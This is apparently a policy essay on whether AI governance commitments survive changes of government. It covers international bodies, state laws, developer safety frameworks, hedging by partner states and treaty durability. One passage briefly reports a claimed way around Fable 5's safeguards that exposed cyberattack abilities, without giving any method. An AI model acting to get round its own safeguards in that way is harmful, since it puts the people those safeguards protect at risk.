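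The scheme opened in February 2025. By then Japan, Britain and the United States, three of the seven governments behind the code, had changed leaders. In the first round, 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published reports. The handover from a political group to a permanent staff seems to have helped, since nobody had to persuade the new leaders to relaunch the idea.

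The scheme is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit companies' answers. The scheme's main benefit for durability is the record it creates. A company's description of its safety work, published before an election, stays public afterwards, and a journalist or a state prosecutor can compare it with what the company does later.

### The UN panel and the call for a global framework

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments, companies and others discuss it. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals for three years, so a new government at home cannot recall them. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

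The American vote did not stop the panel, which presented a preliminary report at the first Dialogue in Geneva in July. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) summarises the panel's warning that safeguards were failing to keep up with what AI can do. But a majority in the General Assembly can't make the United States share test results with the panel or pay its UN dues on time, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that it has delayed or withheld them.

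The two bodies have a fixed timetable. The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, and the next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. That Dialogue's two chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks among governments on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027. A change of government in one country would not cancel any of these dates. But the chairs of the first Dialogue found that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

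At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to develop it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies that build AI (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

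Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor could let the call's deadline pass without breaking any promise. The Secretary-General also has no power to make governments negotiate. The existing bodies give the idea a better chance of surviving, because they can take it up at their 2027 meetings whoever is in charge.

Wide membership is the strongest argument for working through the UN. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never before joined an international discussion of AI. Few of these countries have AI laboratories to inspect, but they can all set conditions for selling to their customers. At the Barbados summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a country's market. The main objection is that the most advanced models come from companies in two countries, so a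 framework that nearly everyone except the United States joined might last for decades but have little effect.

### Which organisations survive

Of 561 international organisations created since 1815, 218 no longer exist, according to a count that Debre and Dijkstra cite. To find out what distinguishes those that survive, they took a random sample of 150 organisations, balanced by region and subject, and added a few of the most prominent ones if the draw had missed them. By 2014, 89 still existed. New organisations had replaced 16 of the others, existing ones had absorbed nine, and 36 had disappeared without a successor.

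The study uses survival analysis, which estimates how each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of dying at any given time. Only the size of the secretariat clearly predicted whether an organisation would die. In the main model, which covers 1945 to 2014, an organisation with more than 50 staff faced roughly a ninth of the risk of a smaller one, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fiftieth to about three fifths. In the model that goes back to 1815, large organisations faced a little under a quarter of the risk that smaller ones did. Wars between members, economic decline and the spread of power among members had no clear effect.

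Clauses that let members withdraw, amend the treaty or end it on a set date made no measurable difference either, although Debre and Dijkstra had expected such flexibility to help an organisation adapt. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die during roughly their first ten years and less likely afterwards. Organisations that had invested in strong institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes, were less likely to be replaced.

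As with Lewis's finding on insulated federal agencies, the result may partly reflect how much governments already valued an organisation, a question that Debre and Dijkstra leave open. Exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. When exact numbers were missing and the literature gave no sign of a large staff, the researchers counted the organisation as small. If some of the failed organisations were large, the study overstates how much size protects an organisation.

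Only four large organisations in the sample dissolved. Three of them, including the League of Nations, ended after upheavals on the scale of the Second World War or the collapse of the Soviet bloc. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is a more useful warning for AI. It promoted computing, and it dissolved because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it.

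These results favour giving AI work to an organisation that already has a large staff. A new one would have to survive its first 20 or 30 years, when the risk of closure is highest. The study counted only bodies with a secretariat, so it would have excluded the network of AI institutes. The OECD's scheme is safer because a large organisation runs it, although such an organisation can survive and still close a small programme.

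An organisation's closure may also matter less than it seems. Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that governments had ended and found that successors took over some of the legal arrangements or assets of 21 of them. If an AI body closed, its testing methods and incident records could pass to another body in the same way, provided somebody had kept them in a usable form.

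### When states leave

Governments withdraw from international organisations less often than the news suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives, supplemented by organisations' records, and found 488 exits since 1914. About 80% were voluntary withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. The 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 average three to four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen recently. By some calculations, governments never carry out about 90% of their threats to leave.

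Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. Governments tend to leave an organisation when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to have less influence later. The two researchers found no systematic link with populism or nationalism, although other political scientists have found that nationalism matters. Organisations with tougher enforcement did not lose members more often, which should reassure negotiators who worry that a strict AI body would drive governments out.

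About half the states that withdraw come back. The United States left UNESCO in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. Partners might take some comfort from the earlier returns, but the first absence lasted 20 years. Even a five-year US absence from an AI body would span several generations of models.

Most departures do not lead to others, though the exit of a powerful country makes further exits more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states had left by 2017. Losing one or even several members does not usually end an organisation, but losing a founding member raises the risk. The United States is a founding member of the AI institutes' network, so its exit would be the most worrying.

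The January 2026 order that took the United States out of the climate convention also covered 65 other bodies. In February 2025, President Trump had ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the country belongs, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) recount in *Exit from International Organizations*. The total of 66 overstates the change, because about half were UN bodies, some of which, such as the UN University, have no member states to withdraw. Only a handful of the 66 were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs.

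None of the 66 exists mainly to govern AI, and the OECD was not among them. But the order did include the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that has issued statements on AI and human rights, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which people often cite as the model for the UN's scientific panel on AI. An administration willing to leave the climate panel would probably not feel bound by the AI panel's findings.

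When a country leaves a multilateral body, the remaining members can sometimes agree on more. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the World Health Organization's members might not have reached their pandemic treaty if the United States had stayed in the negotiations. An AI agreement would gain less from an American absence. A pandemic treaty can improve health care in the countries that join it, but the remaining members of an AI body could not inspect an American laboratory without American cooperation.

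### Standards and foreign law

Companies can continue a practice after the government that requested it has lost interest. Technical standards, which are agreed written methods for doing a job, are the least political way to keep a practice going. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. Once customers ask for the certificate, a company that drops the practice loses sales. A US president also can't easily withdraw the country from ISO, which publishes the standard, because its American member is a private organisation.

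A law can reward companies for following a standard. Texas, for example, offers AI companies a defence in some cases if they found a problem through their own reviews and substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's risk-management guide or with another recognised framework. NIST is a federal agency, so a new administration could rewrite the guide and change what qualifies for the defence, though the option of using another framework limits this risk. Standards of this kind also mostly check how a company is organised, so a certified firm can still release a dangerous model.

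The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act.

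Under the EU AI Act, an American developer that wants European customers must keep testing its models even if the US government stops asking. Running one set of tests for the whole world is usually cheaper than running two, so Americans may benefit from the European rules as well. But a company can delay a model's release in Europe or keep its strongest model for internal use. European officials may also enforce the Act leniently to avoid a trade dispute, especially as CAISI's mission includes resisting such rules.

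### State laws and public promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own safety framework partly enforceable. Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

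The federal government doesn't control either law, so both can outlast a change of president. But Congress could override them, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposes. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court.

Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that no AI statute covers. Federal law and the laws of every state forbid companies to deceive their customers, including through voluntary statements. Zoom, the video-call company, had no legal duty to offer end-to-end encryption, which would have kept calls private even from Zoom. But it told users that it offered this, and in 2020 it settled a Federal Trade Commission case over the false claim. An AI developer that advertised outside testing of all its models and then skipped some would run a similar risk.

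An older case, against Nike, went further. Nike had publicly defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued it for making false statements. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, so rules against false advertising could apply to them. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters limited private lawsuits of this kind to people who had lost money or property, so the attorney general is more likely than a private plaintiff to enforce an AI pledge.

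A pledge is easier to enforce when its wording is specific. A court can decide whether a company ran a test before releasing a model, but it will usually treat "we develop AI responsibly" as ordinary advertising. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump brought together technology executives in September 2026, and that they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. State officials could use that agreement against a signatory only if it contains claims specific enough to be proved false.

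Enforcement also depends on elections. The president appoints the members of the Federal Trade Commission, so a new administration can change what the commission pursues. Most states elect their attorney general separately, which spreads the risk across many offices, although those offices change hands too. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale advised companies to reassess their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

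The same law firm told clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state officials. Companies that follow this advice will make fewer false promises, but they may also make fewer promises overall. A government that wants useful pledges from industry may have to require a minimum by law because, at present, a company that says nothing often runs less legal risk than one that promises a lot.

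### Companies that weakened their own frameworks

Developers have already retreated from several safety promises. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two months later OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It argued that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

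Google's change came two weeks after President Trump took office, but the timing does not prove that politics caused it. All three companies cited competition in some form. The fear of falling behind that leads governments to drop their promises also affects companies, so a company's own framework is a poor substitute for a government commitment. Laws that bind every large developer reduce this problem, since no company loses ground to a rival by complying.

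California's SB 53 was in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it did not prevent the change. The law lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes and explains any important change within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for complying with the law, so changing its better-known policy may not have required even that disclosure. Consumer-protection law does not prevent such changes either, because a company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer deceiving anyone.

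The published frameworks at least give outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied with the law. A regulator could settle such a dispute more easily if the law defined the tests and safeguards, as the EU's code begins to do, instead of leaving each company to write its own.

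### AI agents that obey treaties

A more speculative proposal would build the promise into the AI systems that governments use. In *Treaty-Following AI*, a state deploys agents that follow its instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Partners might then need less intrusive inspections, and the agents would refuse to help a minister break the treaty quietly. The paper acknowledges that technical, legal and political hurdles remain, including how agents should interpret a treaty's text. It focuses on agents that states deploy and largely leaves aside those of private companies. The proposal is weakest against an open change of policy, because a new government could lawfully withdraw from the treaty or replace the agents with ones that lack the restriction. Partners would also have to verify which agents a state was running, so part of the inspection problem would remain.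 The idea could still help during a treaty's notice period, when partners have most reason to fear that the withdrawing government will stop complying early.

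## How partner states protect themselves against a reversal

Supporters of hedging think partner states should concentrate on limiting how much they would lose if the winner of another country's election dropped an AI commitment, because they can control that but not who wins. Treaties, statutes and cross-party votes all depend on politics inside the state that might reverse, whereas a partner can take most of its own precautions without anyone else's agreement.

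### What a risky promise is worth

Suppose a partner gives up c once, when it joins an agreement, and then gains b a year while the other state cooperates. The partner discounts future gains at a yearly rate r, and the other state reverses the commitment with a yearly hazard rate h. Both rates make distant years count for less, so they add, and the expected discounted gain is b/(r + h). Joining is worthwhile if that is more than c.

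The table uses b = 10, r = 5% and c = 100. The two lowest hazards come from research on how long past agreements lasted, and the other two are illustrative.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of reversal within four years | Expected gain | Expected gain with a fallback worth 4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 182 | 189 |
| 1.7% | 7% | 149 | 170 |
| 5% | 18% | 100 | 140 |
| 12% | 38% | 59 | 115 |

Without a fallback, the partner gains substantially at the two lowest hazard rates, breaks even at 5% and loses 41 at 12%. At the 12% rate, the agreement has a 38% chance of ending within one presidential term, and on these figures a sensible government would refuse to join.

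The last column shows the case where the agreement is still worth 4 a year after the reversal, perhaps because the other members keep sharing test results. If s is the yearly value of that fallback, the expected gain becomes (b + hs/r)/(r + h), and joining is worthwhile even at 12%. A partner should count the fallback as a reason to join only if it could not have had the same 4 a year without joining.

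The calculation assumes that the risk of a reversal is the same every year. In practice it probably jumps when a new government takes office, so a partner that pays its costs just before an election takes a bigger risk than the average suggests.

### Agreements that can start without the doubtful state

An entry-into-force clause sets out which states, or how many, must ratify an agreement before it binds anyone. Some clauses let a single country block the agreement. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 countries that must all ratify it. The United States is one of them and has not ratified it, and 30 years later the treaty is still not in force.

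The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, nearly failed in the same way. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%, so after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, nearly every other large emitter had to join. It took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it. The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids this problem because its threshold doesn't depend on any particular country.

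An AI agreement that required its members to hold together more than about 30% of the world's AI computing power would give the United States a veto. Five American companies control about 70% of that computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

Governments set high thresholds for a treaty to take effect because none of them wants to accept costly limits while the biggest competitor stays free of them. An AI agreement could address this by taking effect in stages. A few members could start exchanging incident reports at once, and limits on their developers could wait until the largest AI powers had joined.

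### The trade pact that kept a seat open

The Trans-Pacific Partnership is the best-known agreement to have survived a US withdrawal. Twelve countries signed it in February 2016. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least six of them, together producing at least 85% of the group's economic output. The United States produced about 60% of that output, so when President Trump withdrew in January 2017, the agreement could not take effect.

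The other 11 countries, led by Japan, signed a new agreement in March 2018. It kept nearly all the old text but required only six ratifications and dropped the test of economic size. It took effect that December. The members suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, such as longer protection for some medicines and copyrights. Because these provisions were suspended rather than deleted, a later American government could return and ask the members to revive them.

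Partners can gain a lot by keeping a seat open for a state that leaves. If the doubtful state has a yearly chance q of returning after a reversal, and rejoining costs its partners nothing, the expected gain becomes b/(r + hr/(r + q)). At a hazard of 12%, the gain rises from 59 to 143 if the state returns after four years on average. If it stays away for 20 years, as the United States did after first leaving UNESCO, the gain is only 91, which is still too little to justify joining.

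Almost ten years after leaving the trade pact, the United States has not rejoined. Britain joined in December 2024, and others are moving closer to it. In the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), Canada and the EU promised to work more closely through the EU's trade dialogue with the pact's members.

### Contacts outside the government in office

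Partner states can also talk to the people who may form the next government. In 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating the nuclear deal with Iran, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it, which he did in 2018. The senators meant to damage the deal, but their letter also gave Iran and the European negotiators useful information about the risk of a reversal.

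Since the November 2026 midterms, foreign governments have had reason to ask Democratic committee chairs which AI arrangements they would defend. These talks require tact, because the president's officials may treat them as interference. An opposition party may also change its position after it takes office.

Partner governments can also make agreements with individual American states. California and Quebec linked their carbon markets in 2014, and the link survived a lawsuit that the first Trump administration brought against it and lost in 2020. But elections can reverse state and provincial commitments too. Ontario joined the same market in January 2018 and left within months, after its voters elected a new government.

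The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for some of their agreements with foreign governments. California could probably compare testing methods with a foreign AI institute under a non-binding memorandum. It would have more trouble sharing the confidential safety reports that developers must now send it.

### The 18 days in June 2026

Some governments have dealt directly with AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, and it helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic also gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026).

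Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

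The two sides disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

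The legal basis was also uncertain, because the government relied on export-control law and lawyers have not settled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export (Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed it (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In June the administration also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and it later lifted that restriction too.

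This episode showed partners how fast they could lose access, without any of the notice that a treaty might have given them. It did not reverse an international commitment, since the foreign users had an offer from a company rather than a promise from the US government. But it happened without an election, which suggests that partners who prepare only for elections underestimate the risk, since a government can also change its policy in the middle of a term.

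Few of the usual precautions would have helped much. A country with its own data centres still could not have run Mythos on them, because Anthropic controls the model. It could have kept using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these would have been enough for many tasks.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review such security concerns and choose a proportionate remedy, with a route to mutual recognition between allies. That might give partners some warning, but it is not really a precaution they can take themselves, because Congress would have to act first.

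### What other governments have done

Canada has been especially active. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that countries should not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). He proposed coalitions that form issue by issue. William Hague, the former British foreign secretary, also takes up this approach (Hague, 2026).

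The EU has become Canada's main partner in this. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) links the memorandum of understanding they agreed on AI to sharing talent and helping small firms adopt the technology. On 30 October 2026 they launched an "Alliance for the Future". According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), Canada has joined Europe's supercomputing partnership, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The two sides are also working out terms for Canada to become the EU's first associate member.

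These arrangements are not equally durable. The alliance rests on a joint statement, which a new Canadian government could drop as easily as an American president can drop a pledge. EU law established the supercomputing partnership as a body with its own budget and staff, so Canada's place in it should be harder to lose through neglect. The Logic reported that the EU had wanted Canada to be its first offshore member. Canada also has a digital alliance with Germany, where the software company SAP sells AI products jointly with Canada's Cohere.

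Britain has been more careful about how it describes its hedging. In spring 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced work with other "middle powers" on AI security, but said this should not be seen as weakening the country's relationship with the United States. Britain also has a Sovereign AI unit, which invests in companies much as a venture capital firm does (Bennett School of Public Policy (2026)). One of its investments is in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's American parent founded. This investment offers little protection against a decision by the US government, though it may be good industrial policy.

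RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada should work together on deploying AI because neither is large enough alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a larger group, in which Japan, South Korea and Europe would share the cost of large training runs, testing and computing power while each country kept control of how it used the results. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and a supermajority would approve the main spending decisions so that no single government could block them.

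Brookings compares two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing because it had capital, a company responsible for delivery and customers that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, which was supposed to connect European cloud services, had a standards association and little money, and never produced a rival to the American providers. An AI coalition that consists mainly of summit statements would probably fail as Gaia-X did.

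### The limits of national computing capacity

A government that owns its computers is harder to cut off. But a national system is smaller and probably more expensive than capacity rented from an American company, and the money could instead help hospitals or firms use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* compares the 2 billion Canadian dollars that Canada's government has committed to computing with the 13 billion that Meta plans to spend on a single data centre in Alberta.

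The gap is just as wide in Europe. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from investors. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The first European sites are unlikely to open before mid-2028, so they would not protect Europe against a reversal by the current American administration until its last months.

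Owning AI infrastructure doesn't remove a partner state's dependence on the United States. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories. Its planned cluster will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so US export rules will still affect it. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips and keeping open-weight models as a reserve. This would keep the most important services running for a while but wouldn't close the gap with the leading American systems.

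The value of a fallback depends on the gap between the best AI models and cheaper ones, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". A country that loses access to the best models loses little if cheaper ones are nearly as good. But if progress is fast and the gap is wide, the United States has more reason and more power to restrict access, and a modest national data centre won't make up for the loss.

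Winter-Levy therefore recommends that countries look for chokepoints, parts of the supply chain that the American industry can't easily replace. Europe, Japan and South Korea make much of the equipment, materials and memory that advanced chips require. Brookings agrees that this mutual dependence should encourage restraint but warns that using it as a threat could start the confrontation the partners want to avoid. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) objects to the related idea of combining Europe's industrial expertise with American frontier models, because she expects this to make Europe more dependent.

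### The American letter to 35 countries

The United States has started to object to some kinds of hedging. In August 2026, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan to make partners choose between the American and Chinese AI ecosystems. The State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

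The draft letter concerns Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Members get access to shared investment opportunities. The letter would deny that access to any country that also joined China's competing initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping launched in July 2026.

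Only Kazakhstan belonged to both camps, which makes it an extreme case of the "strategic ambiguity" that *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies in countries between the two powers. Few other governments would have to give up a membership, so the letter would mainly discourage new memberships.

The draft does not forbid American allies to cooperate with one another. But Brookings expects that Washington might resist a coalition of middle powers too, for example by attaching conditions to chip licences or pressuring countries that depend on it for defence. A partner that hedges has to weigh the risk of such penalties.

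Some governments prefer to choose one side and negotiate good terms. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre project. Close alignment may well bring more chips and investment than hedging. But alignment would not have helped in June 2026, because the order on Anthropic's models made no exception for friendly countries.

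### Whether doubts about the United States lead to hedging

In Myrick's experiment, reading about American policy disagreements made British people warier of new partnerships, which suggests why allies might want these precautions. Even in the control group, most people thought the United States no longer kept its commitments to other countries, though most still expected it to defend Britain.

British views of the United States as a partner also varied by party, with Conservative supporters much more favourable. A change of government in London could therefore alter how far Britain hedges, whoever is US president.

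Myrick's earlier account of the project, in *Featured Graduate Student Research*, describes a second experiment on 150 members of the British Parliament, with results similar to those for the public. Myrick's 2022 article covers only the public and leaves open how officials would react. Evidence on the people who would decide whether to hedge is therefore limited.

Myrick also left for later research the question of whether such doubts change what allies do. Canada's recent behaviour fits the idea that they do, but the Council on Foreign Relations links it to a trade war with the United States, the loss of Mythos and a wider change in world politics. Polarisation may have had little to do with it.

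### Whether hedging makes a reversal more likely

Hedging against a reversal could help to cause one. A partner with a good fallback has less reason to protest when the other state leaves, which makes leaving easier for a new government. The partner may also put less money and staff into the agreement, and opponents in the other country can then argue that the agreement was never worth much.

The earlier calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. At a hazard of 12%, a fallback worth 4 a year raises the expected gain from 59 to 115. Even if hedging doubled the hazard to 24%, the gain would still be about 101, just enough to justify joining. But if the other state is very reliable, with a hazard of 0.5%, and hedging raises that to 1.7%, the gain falls from 182 to 170 despite the fallback, even before subtracting what the partner spends on precautions. Hedging therefore makes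 sense when the other state's reliability is in doubt, but it can be a mistake otherwise.

The form of the precaution can also affect what a departing state does next. When the Trans-Pacific pact went ahead without the United States, American farmers faced higher tariffs in Japan than their Australian and Canadian competitors did. The pact's survival led the Trump administration to negotiate a separate deal with Japan in 2019, which removed much of the disadvantage but gave the United States less reason to rejoin.

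Members of an AI agreement could decide in advance what a former member may still receive. If institutes keep sharing their test results with a government that has left, that government loses little by leaving. If they withhold everything, a warning that both sides need may not get through. A reasonable compromise would be to keep an emergency channel open to everyone and reserve the detailed results for members.

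National data centres and separate coalitions reduce a partner's loss when a government leaves an agreement, but they don't add to that government's loss, so they don't put the same pressure on it. They are also easier to portray as hostile. A partner that wants the United States to stay in an agreement should probably begin with rules that keep the agreement running, and describe any larger investments as an addition to the relationship, as Kendall did.

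## Whether legal form makes a commitment last

Partners could spend less on precautions if they knew that a ratified treaty was harder to reverse than other agreements. American treaties tend to last longer than executive agreements, but this may be because presidents mainly ratify agreements that would have lasted anyway. If so, ratifying a contested AI agreement would give its partners little extra assurance that it will last.

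### Thirty years of American agreements

The main evidence is Nyarko's study of 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's published list of agreements it considers in force. He classified agreements with a Senate document number as treaties and the rest as executive agreements.

Only about 5% of the agreements, or roughly 400, were treaties. About a fifth of all the agreements ended during the period. The rest were still in force when the data stopped, so their full lifespan is unknown. Their data can still be used in survival analysis, the method Debre and Dijkstra used for international organisations. For example, an agreement signed in 1990 and still in force in 2012 counts as having lasted at least 22 years.

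Nyarko mainly used a standard version of the method, the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard of a baseline agreement at age t, x is a feature of the agreement, such as whether it is a treaty, and β measures how much that feature raises or lowers the hazard. If β is −1.2 for treaties, a treaty has about 30% of the hazard of a similar executive agreement, which is close to what Nyarko found. In this model, the hazard can rise or fall with age, but the ratio between the two forms stays the same.

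Other differences between agreements could produce the same pattern, so Nyarko controlled for the president who signed, the subject and the partner country. Some versions of the model also controlled for divided government and the share of Senate seats held by the president's party. Another replaced the seat share with a score that also reflects how consistently each party's senators vote together. Treaties lasted longer in every version, and in a second type of model designed for annual data.

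The State Department's list does not separate sole executive agreements from those that Congress authorised. In earlier counts, sole agreements made up 5% to 6% of the total. Nyarko therefore removed up to a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived and treating them all as sole executive agreements, and found that treaties still lasted longer.

### From the estimate to yearly odds

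Nyarko illustrates the result with a "typical" agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Its estimated cumulative hazard over the whole period is 0.15 as a treaty and 0.5 as an executive agreement. The working paper calls these figures probabilities of breakdown, which overstates the risk, because a cumulative hazard is the sum of the risks in each year and can exceed 1.

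The share of agreements that end is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. By this formula, about 14% of treaties and just under 40% of executive agreements end, consistent with the 0.14 and 0.4 that the paper reports from its survival curves. Nyarko's summary of the article published in 2019 gives the same number of agreements and the same conclusion.

Spread evenly over 30 years, the cumulative hazards come to about 0.5% a year for treaties and 1.7% for executive agreements. At those rates, a treaty has about a 96% chance of lasting through two presidential terms, and an executive agreement about 87%. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. A fifth of all agreements ended, and they were observed for about 15 years on average, so roughly 1.3% ended each year.

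Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time is a simplification. The agreements that ended had lasted only 7.3 years on average, partly because the data cover only 30 years, but perhaps also because the risk is higher early on. If so, the chances of lasting eight years would be somewhat lower for both legal forms.

### When a treaty is worth the risk of a lost vote

A president can use these figures to decide when to risk a Senate vote. Suppose that ratification causes the whole difference in durability, which is the most favourable assumption for treaties, and that the agreement is lost if the Senate rejects it. Seeking a treaty then gives the agreement a better chance of lasting only if the chance of Senate approval exceeds the executive agreement's chance of survival divided by the ratified treaty's.

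| Yearly hazard as an executive agreement | Period | Survives as an executive agreement | Survives as a treaty | Chance of Senate approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 8 years | 87% | 96% | 91% |
| 1.7% | 30 years | 61% | 86% | 70% |
| 12% | 8 years | 38% | 75% | 51% |

The last row uses the highest hazard from the earlier hedging calculation and assumes that ratification would reduce it by the same proportion, to 3.6%.

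For an ordinary agreement over eight years, a president should ask for a vote only when approval is almost certain. AI changes so quickly that eight years is probably a more useful period to plan for than thirty. A president can accept lower odds of approval when the agreement is likely to face a hostile successor, and in the last row a 50% chance is nearly enough. But an agreement that the other party wants to abandon is also unlikely to get 67 votes, so ratification is often hardest to get when it would help most.

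### Agreements that were meant to end

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that Nyarko's biggest omission is how long governments intended each agreement to last. Suppose no government ever broke an agreement early, but 14% of treaties and 40% of executive agreements had end dates within the 30 years. Nyarko's results would look much the same, even though both forms would be perfectly reliable.

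Koremenos tests this idea with a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004. More than half had a planned end. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end. They were also more likely to deal with unpredictable matters, such as crop prices, where governments prefer to set terms for a few years and then revise them.

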